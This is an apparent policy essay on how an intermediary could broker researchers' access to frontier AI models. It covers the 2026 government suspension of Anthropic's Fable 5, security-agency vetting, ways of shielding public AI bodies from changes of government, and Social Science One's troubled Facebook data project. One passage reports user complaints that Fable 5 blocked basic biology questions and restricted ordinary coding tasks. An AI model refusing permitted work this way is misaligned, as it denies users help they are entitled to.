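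### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The aim was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The program grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). In early June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards against misuse.

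Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the letter ordering the suspension contained no specific details of the security concern.

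Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says Amazon researchers had found it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and replied that it had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic wanted its product back, and nobody had the job of checking its claim, though an outsider could have done so by giving the other models the same task. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* also complained that there was no neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

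The two sides negotiated instead. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls after Anthropic added new safeguards. Fable 5 returned the next day, but some cybersecurity questions now went to a weaker model. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 was blocking basic biology questions and restricting ordinary coding tasks. A researcher using Fable 5 for a study would have lost three weeks and come back to a system that behaved differently, and would have had no part in the talks.

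The order also affected people the government presumably wanted to have access. The NSA's own red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, reportedly lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the cutoff surprised Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence allies.

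### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies are supposed to find and fix software vulnerabilities together. Until then Anthropic had chosen the partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those in Daybreak, its own program for access to a cybersecurity model. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts.

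The evidence for a formal approval requirement is fairly weak. CNBC's sources were anonymous, and *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same shift of power but relies on CNBC. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, that meetings and tests with its experts are voluntary, and that companies alone decide the timing and scope.

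The two accounts may not differ much, though, because companies might ask for approval even if no rule requires it. Anthropic had just had its best models shut down, and OpenAI had limited its newest ones to "trusted partners" at the government's request. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes of the executive order that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

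By September companies were competing to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that the membership rules were unclear to everyone outside the administration. Glasswing and Daybreak mainly serve companies and cyber defenders, so the confusion need not affect a university team that wants to study deception. But if Washington comes to expect a say over every early user, that expectation would also apply to a broker that receives the models.

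Researchers may also have trouble getting the government's own findings. Senator Budd's office (2026) pointed out in its *CAISI Letter* that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments of the most capable models with developers and researchers.

### The reported request for a pause

Cryptography became an issue again in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration and AI companies held talks that stayed secret for months. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. *NSA says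 it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement didn't mention a pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers test systems by attacking them, so these safeguards could also block honest research unless somebody can grant exceptions.

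The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had published an essay the day before. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but shouldn't slow down discovery. People come to trust codes that survive attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may still find them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but she would probably hold this view anyway, since cryptographers have openly attacked and repaired codes for decades.

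Whether a pause makes sense depends largely on how China would most likely get such a result. If its researchers would find the weakness themselves within a few months, a pause would mostly delay defenders. If they would need to steal it from an American company, a pause would help by leaving them nothing to steal. Goldwasser's argument looks stronger for now, because the companies already knew about serious weaknesses and everyone needed to learn which systems to replace. It would be weaker if the next step were a working attack that only one company's unreleased model could devise.

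### The case for letting security agencies decide

A security agency may know things about a threat that it can't tell a broker. It might have intercepted a plan to use a certain model against a power grid, or know that one applicant's laboratory passes its results to a foreign army. A panel of professors reviewing the application would see only a reasonable proposal from a reputable university.

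Some of the danger is also visible to outsiders. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems within hours. No agency has confirmed this, and Warner didn't say which systems. Even if he exaggerated, a university that wants such a model with its safeguards removed should expect someone to check who will use it. Security agencies have experience with such checks, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models thoroughly.

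Foreign governments do seek access. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore, according to Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a *New York Times* report. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Anthropic refused without a government order, so the episode is better evidence for vetting applicants than for having a security agency vet them. A less obvious applicant, such as a visiting scholar with an undisclosed military post, might get past a company or a broker.

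### The case against

Secrecy about refusals is probably the biggest problem. The June order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first, and RUSI objects that outsiders can't see the criteria. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without announcing it, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He still considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He may be right, but when refusals are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was justified or just protected an agency from embarrassment.

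The NSA also has its own interests. It uses AI and is pushing to adopt it faster, as Defense One reported in August. It still has to break other people's codes while protecting American ones. It might sincerely object to a study of how models aid surveillance because the results would make its own work harder. A broker that couldn't read the NSA's reasons couldn't tell that the objection served the agency's interests.

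Security control also tends to exclude foreigners. Suppose one of the four researchers who want to test a model for deception is Canadian. Under the June order she would have lost access even while working at an American university. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access as an export, even inside the country, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that this rule can also cover contractors and internal tools that automatically pass requests to a restricted model. A laboratory might find it easier to leave her out of the project than to check every tool she uses. RUSI expects foreign researchers who can't rely on American models to turn to openly available ones, including Chinese ones, over which the US has little control.

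A security agency's effect on research topics would be harder to notice. Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle all concern cybersecurity, and RUSI observes that some independent evaluators have moved towards national security work, as have the US and UK government institutes, which changed their names to match. If a security agency helps to choose projects, it will favour the harms it understands, such as cyberattacks and weapons. It has no reason to make room for a study of whether chatbots worsen teenagers' depression, even if it has no particular reason to oppose one. No single refusal would reveal this bias, so to detect it a broker would have to compare the topics it approves with those that researchers propose.

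### Advice or a veto

The Adleman case suggests that a security agency can advise a funder without having a veto. The NSF listened to the NSA, insisted on reasons and then funded the work. It could do this because it had its own money and a clear legal right to make the grant. An AI broker would be in a weaker position even with a secure budget, because the agency could bypass it and call the developer. If the developer then withdrew the model "for technical reasons", the broker could not give researchers access to it, even if the broker had rejected the agency's advice.

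So the rules would have to cover the developer too. Its agreement with the broker could let it withdraw a model on security grounds only if it receives a formal government order or gives the broker its own reasons in writing. The agency would have a fixed period to object, after which the broker could go ahead. The review clause in Adleman's grant worked this way, since he had to delay publication only if the government finished its review within 60 days.

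The government should still be able to block access in a real emergency, but it should do so openly, by an order under a statute, rather than through advice that nobody dares to reject. Anthropic accepted this in June, when it wrote that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The European Union's AI Act is closer to this because it sets out the powers to demand information and evaluate models in published law.

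Written reasons would need to be more specific than "national security". They should identify the harm the agency fears and explain how the requested access would make that harm more likely, compared with models that anyone can already use. Anthropic could have answered such an objection in June with a simple comparison. The reasons should also state when the objection expires and what would remove it, such as a secure room or the exclusion of one dataset. The Study Group's phrase "to the extent feasible" is too weak, because an agency can always say that a full explanation isn't feasible.

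Some of an agency's reasons for objecting will have to stay classified, so a few of the broker's staff would need security clearances. That would give the government some influence over whom the broker can employ, as it has at defense research centers. This still seems better than the position of the Study Group, whose members had to recommend rules without being able to judge the danger. The applicant could receive an unclassified summary and would at least know that an agency had objected. The broker could publish yearly totals of objections and of the cases in which it granted access anyway.

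An appeals panel would need more independence than the Study Group's committee, since the executive branch would have chosen all five of that committee's members. That hardly mattered in 1981, when an author who lost could publish anyway. If a refusal is binding, most of the panel should come from outside the executive branch, and the panel should have engineers with security clearances who can test the agency's claim on the model itself. It would also have to decide quickly. The Fable dispute ended in 18 days, but Anthropic, unlike four academics, could negotiate directly with the Commerce Secretary.

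A court would also have to be able to review the panel's decisions. Pierce thought the arms export rules were unconstitutional partly because they didn't guarantee that a judge would review a ban on publication. Researchers who are refused access to a private company's model probably couldn't make the same argument, because nobody has forbidden them to publish anything. Congress would therefore have to give them a right to appeal.

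## Public money when governments change: AI institutes and the devices meant to protect them

A broker that meant to overrule a security agency would need money and a mandate that the agency's allies in government couldn't quickly take away. Public bodies get both from politicians, so a change of government can threaten both. Since 2023, three public AI bodies have been through a change of government or of priorities. The American and British AI institutes are evaluators, because they test models themselves. The National AI Research Resource, which allocates computing and model credits, is closer to a broker. New governments altered all three fairly easily. Some older institutions had legal protections meant to prevent such changes, and the actions of Donald Trump's second administration and Congress in 2025 showed how well those protections worked.

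### The American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after an executive order on AI safety, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. No statute established the institute, but Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal year 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director.

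Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Kelly left a few weeks later. The institute survived because NIST could run it under its general powers. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center, which had begun by examining American companies' models, was now also expected to guard American technology against burdensome foreign rules.

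The center then had trouble keeping a director. One got the job in April 2026 and lost it within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center still had no permanent director in November. By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI.

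The center had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, so this claim has weaker support than the lack of published assessments, which anyone can check. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

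Meanwhile the center's budget hardly changed. The spending deal for fiscal 2026 again allowed it up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That is small even for a specialist body, and far less than METR had raised from donors. The same deal gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for its AI research as a whole but set only a maximum for the center, so NIST could spend less than $10 million on it without breaking the agreement.

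The center had about as much money under Trump as under Biden, but it still lost its original mandate and several directors, and it stopped publishing regularly. A guaranteed budget would therefore have done little to protect it. A broker designed mainly to survive budget cuts would still be exposed to this kind of failure.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical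 experts the center could hire.

An authorisation only permits spending, and appropriators have to supply the money separately. For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million and told NIST to use part of it for grants on the security and location tracking of AI chips, so some of the increase would pay for a new task. A statute would still help, because a Commerce Secretary couldn't abolish the center with an announcement, though the Secretary could still choose a compliant director.

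### The research resource

The National AI Research Resource has had an easier time. Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020, and the resulting task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Biden's 2023 order told the NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 with contributions from other agencies and from companies. The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order a year later. The NSF has its own legal authority to support research, and the Trump administration endorsed the resource in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

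The pilot got $30 million for fiscal 2026, about 7% of the yearly average that the task force had wanted, but the appropriation still protected it. Trump's budget proposal for that year would have cut the science agencies by 24% to 57%, as Federal Budget IQ recounts, but Congress rejected most of the cuts and the House passed the final deal 397 to 28. The deal also barred agencies from cutting any listed program without the appropriations committees' approval. Yearly votes expose a public body to politics, but they also give its supporters in the legislature a regular chance to defend it.

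In September 2026 the NSF set up an operations center for the resource. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the center jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The House science committee had voted 29–0 in June for a bill to put the resource into law. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill too, argued that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

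He was also drafting a wider package with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call, it would give both the testing center and the research resource legal status and override many state AI laws. The package could get both bodies into law faster than separate bills would, but it could also delay them because of a dispute over state powers that has little to do with either.

Better legal status wouldn't stop companies from attaching conditions to the credits they donate, as Anthropic did.

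### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government began its AI safety work in 2023 with a taskforce and an initial £100 million, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute defines its job. Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth.

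In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle didn't need a vote in Parliament to drop those subjects, and a later minister could restore them or drop others just as easily.

The institute has had much more money than its American counterpart. The US center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. Kyle said in November 2024 that a bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. The government introduced no such bill in 2025. Support from both parties that governed Britain in this period has protected the institute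 so far, but that support may not last.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, the administration's main response to worries about AI safety in 2026 was a set of promises from the companies. On 29 September, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

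The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, in Free Press Journal, contains most of the text describing them. First, the company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers.

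Under these terms, the company chooses its auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's directors. METR and Transluce already had roughly this arrangement with Anthropic and OpenAI. University researchers who want to study a model get nothing from the Accord unless a company picks them.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem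 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Four weeks is a short time to find a new auditor, so the deadline probably favours evaluators the companies already know.

It is unclear who would notice a broken promise. By early November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). At its meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the national cyber director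 run the task force's working group on the Accord, so security officials oversee these promises as well as Gold Eagle.

Almost nothing in the Accord binds this administration or would bind the next. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter system but doesn't create one. A new president wouldn't need to revoke the Accord and could just stop asking about it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to work, and this seems right.

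Some practices the companies adopt because of the Accord could outlast it. An auditor might have a contract for several years, and a board committee with written duties tends to keep meeting. Investors might sue a company that advertised its audits and then quietly dropped them, whoever was president. But these protections come from private contracts and securities law, and the Accord adds little to them.

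### Four devices and four threats

A new government can cut a public body's annual funding, issue an executive order against it, appoint someone hostile to run it, or pass a new law. The older institutions tried four ways to protect themselves.

| Device | Yearly cut | Executive order | Hostile appointment | New statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money voted years in advance | Delays it | Mostly stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
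| Money from outside the yearly budget | Stops it | Stops an order to cut the money | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Separate corporate status | Doesn't stop it | Gives grounds to sue | Fails if the president controls the board | Doesn't stop it |
| Delivery by an independent body | Delays it if the grant runs for years | Partly stops it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |

#### Paying in advance: the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

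The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to American public radio and television stations. From the 1970s, Congress approved its funds two years in advance, so that politicians who disliked a current program could threaten only later budgets. The corporation was also legally private, although the president chose its board.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to stop funding NPR and PBS, the main public radio and television networks. The corporation answered that it wasn't a federal agency and didn't take such orders. The order alone didn't take away its money, but in July Congress passed a law cancelling about $1.1 billion, all of its funding for the next two years. The vote was 51–48 in the Senate and 216–213 in the House. The corporation announced in August that it would close, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

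The Senate's rules made this easier. An ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a 1974 law lets a simple majority cancel the money later at the president's request.

Advance funding protected the corporation from slow pressure for decades but failed against a determined majority. A broker could do somewhat better by receiving several years' money at once and holding it in its own account. Congress needs only a few lines in a bill to cancel money that the Treasury hasn't yet paid out, but it would find it harder to recover an endowment that legally belongs to someone else.

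#### Money from outside the budget: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to police lenders, it wanted to keep members sympathetic to banks from withholding the bureau's funding. The bureau's director therefore requests the money it needs from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a cap originally set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Payday lenders sued, arguing that the Constitution required Congress to appropriate the money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two.

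Nine months later, in February 2025, Russell Vought, whom Trump had made the bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. He also ordered its staff to stop most of their work. Unions and other groups sued, and a judge temporarily blocked much of the attempted shutdown. In July 2025 Congress cut the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

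This device did stop the yearly cut, as intended. But a right to draw money is useless if the person who holds it refuses to use it. A broker with such an income, including one funded by a levy, should receive the money automatically on a fixed date. Its director would then have to explain why money was left unspent, which is harder than not asking for it.

#### A separate corporation: the US Institute of Peace

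Congress set up the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation that studies conflicts and helps settle them. The president appointed 12 of its 15 board members with the Senate's approval, and the law limited his grounds for dismissing them. The institute still depended on yearly appropriations.

In February 2025 Trump ordered the United States Institute of Peace to shrink to the minimum the law required. In March the White House dismissed most of its board. The three remaining members, who held their seats because of their government jobs, replaced the institute's president. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, then entered its headquarters with police help.

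In May a federal judge ruled that the takeover was unlawful and returned the institute to its former leaders. An appeals court suspended her ruling in June, and the administration regained control while the litigation continued. By then most of the staff had lost their jobs twice. Even if the institute finally won in court, it would already have lost much of its staff and work, so corporate status offers weak protection against a government that takes control before the courts can rule.

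The appeals court thought the institute probably exercised enough executive power in foreign affairs that the president was entitled to remove its board. A president could argue that an American broker also exercised executive power if it vetted foreign researchers or enforced export rules for the government. A broker that administered research agreements between universities and companies would be safer, especially if universities or scientific societies appointed most of its board.

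#### Delivery through an independent body: CIFAR

Canada announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a government agency, does the work that the government directs. CIFAR, a research charity, runs a separate research program in which scientists propose the projects. It has also run much of Canada's national AI strategy since 2017.

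Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025. His government put more weight on adopting AI and less on warning about it, but CIFAR's program continued. This was a mild test, because both men led the Liberal Party and neither was hostile to the program. Still, a Canadian minister who wanted to end research on a topic such as deceptive models couldn't just appoint a new head of CIFAR. The minister would have to change or break the funding agreement, or wait for it to expire.

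American experience suggests that governments can break such agreements more easily than one might expect. In July 2025 the NSF suspended hundreds of research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, in a dispute that had little to do with the research, and in August a judge ordered it to restore them. The University of California, San Diego, which will help to run the operations center for the National AI Research Resource, belongs to the same university system. A government that can't dictate to a charity or a university can still threaten its other grants, which is a serious threat to an organisation that gets most of its income from that government.

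### The case for letting politicians interfere

A new statute can override all four devices, but some people would say the devices still give too much protection. If nobody can cut a body's budget, replace its leaders or give it orders, voters can't correct it when it goes wrong. Justice Samuel Alito made a version of this argument in his dissent in the consumer bureau case, objecting that the bureau could finance its own agenda without control by Congress.

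The objection is stronger for a broker than for a broadcaster. Suppose developers had captured the broker through its staff, and it spent ten years approving studies that were harmless to them. The rules meant to keep politics out would hinder a minister who tried to fix this, since a guaranteed income protects a captured board as well as an honest one. Not all changes of mandate are abuses, either. Kyle's decision to drop bias from the British institute's work may have been mistaken, but an elected government is entitled to decide what public money is for.

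The best reply is that politicians should be able to change a broker's rules but not decide individual cases. Congress closed the Corporation for Public Broadcasting by recorded votes, so listeners who object can vote against the members responsible. Nobody in Congress voted to stop the US testing center from publishing, and members had to write letters to find out why it had stopped. Closing the Corporation was democratic correction, whatever one thinks of the decision, but it is hard to say the same of the testing center because the public couldn't see who had made the decision or why.

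Even so, a narrow vote can end in a week an institution that took decades to build. The House majority against public broadcasting was three votes. No charter can rule this out, because one legislature can't prevent the next from repealing its laws. But a charter could let research that the broker has already approved run to its end, with the money for it held outside the government. The four researchers studying deception would then finish their six months even if Congress voted to close the broker in the second month.

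To guard against capture, the charter could require an outside review every few years that would compare the applications the broker received with those it approved and send the results to the legislature. If the broker's funding ended automatically at each review, its staff would avoid controversial projects during the year before. It would be better for the funding to continue unless legislators voted to stop it.

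## Social Science One and the Facebook URLs dataset

An intermediary can be independent of politicians and still get little access from the company whose systems researchers want to study. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One in 2018 so that academics could study Facebook's effect on elections. Foundations paid for the research and academics made the decisions, so it did not depend on a legislature's votes. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI access intermediary, since it allocated access to data that one company owned and could withhold.

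### How the design was supposed to work

According to King and Persily's *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), a company's employees and consultants can see its data but usually need its approval to publish, while outside academics can publish what they like but don't get the data. Since no company would give one person both access to its data and freedom to publish, King and Persily divided these privileges between two groups of academics.

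The first group was a commission of senior scholars. Its core members signed confidentiality agreements with Facebook and could ask about any data, system or policy that bore on the research. In return, they agreed not to publish from what they saw without the company's approval, and they couldn't apply for the project's grants. This arrangement addressed the information problem, since an ordinary applicant can't request a dataset she doesn't know exists or check a company's claim that it doesn't keep certain data. Commission members could find out, and Facebook had less reason to hide things from people who needed its approval to publish.

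The commission would then draw up research questions and invite the second group, independent academics, to apply for data. King told Social Science Space (2018) that the arrangement should keep Facebook from "only choosing the ones where they'll look good".

Eight foundations, including the Charles Koch Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Network, paid for the research from a central pool. None had a formal role in approving grants, and no foundation could fund a study alone. The foundations also paid the commission's core members. The pool therefore kept both Facebook and any donor with a political agenda from buying influence. King and Persily didn't rule out company money, since large companies are much richer than foundations, but the money would have had to pass through an independent trust.

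The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit that supports academic research, organised the peer review and paid out the grants. Neither Facebook nor the foundations could choose reviewers, so the company couldn't fill the program with friendly academics. The commission made the final decision on each proposal because it knew which topics involved trade secrets or pending lawsuits. An applicant rejected for such a reason presumably couldn't find out what it was.

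Facebook could read findings before publication but could not veto them. The contract, quoted in Meta's *Policy guide*, gave the company at least 30 days to review each draft, solely for confidential information or personal data. In *Research Data Agreement*, King and Persily promised to report publicly if Facebook abused this review. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, a Princeton researcher who wanted to study political advertising with a related Facebook tool, withdrew his application when he read the same clause in its contract (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy 2021).

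That left the threat of exclusion. If Facebook broke its promises, Social Science One had a duty to say so publicly and didn't need the company's permission. It had no other remedy, and it wasn't a party to the contract, which each researcher's university signed directly with Facebook. Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* later warned applicants that Facebook considered the contract's terms "strictly non-negotiable" unless they broke local law.

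Facebook also kept more control than the phrase "no veto" suggests. It chose the general topics and, jointly with the funders, the co-chairs. It could stop a project that threatened its legal obligations, its users' privacy or its "competitive standing", a term that could be interpreted broadly. Facebook described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning that it would concern upcoming elections. Yet the public anger that made the partnership possible was about the 2016 American election and Brexit referendum. The data that Facebook eventually supplied begins on 1 January 2017, after both votes.

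### Twenty months of waiting

Axios' *Facebook gives researchers massive data set to study misinformation* (July 2018) reported that, according to Social Science One, Facebook had handed over roughly a petabyte of data. King and Persily expected the remaining work to take about two months, but it took twenty.

Much of the delay concerned privacy law. In early 2018 Facebook had been caught up in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic sold users' data to a political consulting firm in breach of his agreement with Facebook. The company was also subject to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and to a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. It sometimes argued that the law and the settlement prevented researchers from analysing data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed with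 this reading in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine. They also found that Facebook lacked the engineering to share data on this scale and dozens of its employees had to build it.

So Facebook wasn't necessarily stalling. But the broker couldn't make the company test its legal theory before a regulator or a judge, and a cautious lawyer at Facebook could delay the project as much as an executive who opposed it.

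On 27 August 2019, the foundations complained in a letter that 83 scholars had received only part of the data they had been told to expect, and that some could not complete their research. They recommended winding the project down if Facebook didn't deliver the rest by 30 September. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) quotes the letter.

About two weeks before the deadline, Facebook released a reduced dataset. According to Social Science One, it covered about 32 million web addresses (URLs) and contained 544 million values, but included only the links and how often people had shared them publicly. Researchers couldn't use it to find out who had seen or clicked on a false story. The foundations did not extend their support, and the Hewlett Foundation (2019) announced that the original project would end that December.

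The ultimatum may have hurried Facebook a little, but it was weak leverage because the foundations' money went to researchers. Withdrawing that money mostly hurt the researchers, and Facebook risked only some bad publicity. The Social Science Research Council limited the damage by paying existing grants in full whether or not the data arrived.

In December the project's eight European advisers and both co-chairs published a joint complaint on Social Science One's website, calling the situation "untenable" and the reduced dataset "extremely limited in scientific value". King and Persily deserve credit for signing, because they were criticising a partner they still needed. The signatories also asked for independent auditors to verify what platforms supplied, because researchers had to trust that the data was complete and accurate. Less than two years later, one of the signatories, Fabio Giglietto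 of the University of Urbino, discovered that the data was not complete and accurate.

### The dataset

The full URLs dataset finally appeared in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that people around the world had each shared publicly more than 100 times. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers, roughly 18,000 times as many as the reduced version. For each link, it gave the number of people who had viewed, clicked, shared or liked it, broken down by traits such as age, country and, for Americans, political leaning. No internet company had previously given academics figures on how many people saw a link.

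Facebook protected the dataset with differential privacy. It added random noise to the totals and removed some values so that nobody could use the data to work out what any one person had done. As a result, analysts get less certain results and can't study small groups, and they will reach biased conclusions if they treat the noisy totals as exact.

King and Persily had thought that totals, vetted researchers and audits would protect users well enough, but Facebook's lawyers wanted more protection. King then helped develop statistical methods to correct for the noise added to the data for privacy. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King 2022) describes these methods. By then the dataset had grown to more than 40 trillion values. It was an achievement, although King and Persily wrote that the "original data is not on offer" and conceded that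 some valid questions might now be impossible to answer.

### The missing half

In August 2021 Giglietto compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had just published on its most popular posts, and the figures didn't match. Facebook investigated and apologised to researchers on a conference call on 10 September. It had left out the roughly half of its American users whose political leanings it couldn't detect. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) first reported the mistake. Facebook blamed a technical error, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Data from other countries was unaffected.

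King told The Washington Post that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data over 19 months and that dozens of papers relied on it, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The flaw did not affect studies of Italy, but a study of how politically uninterested Americans come across false news would have been missing the people it was about. Researchers depended on Facebook to correct the data, and nobody could measure the harm until it did.

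*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, published only weeks before the apology, found that the dataset exaggerated the share of clicks that went to fake news. The dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly. An addendum (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) soon compared the flawed and corrected versions. In December 2018, fake news received 10% of clicks in the flawed version, 7% in the corrected version and 2.5% in a representative sample. The exaggeration fell from about four times to about three, and the paper's main finding still held.

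The missing users had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is good evidence that the company left them out by accident. But the error went unnoticed for 19 months, so the broker could also miss one that made Facebook look better.

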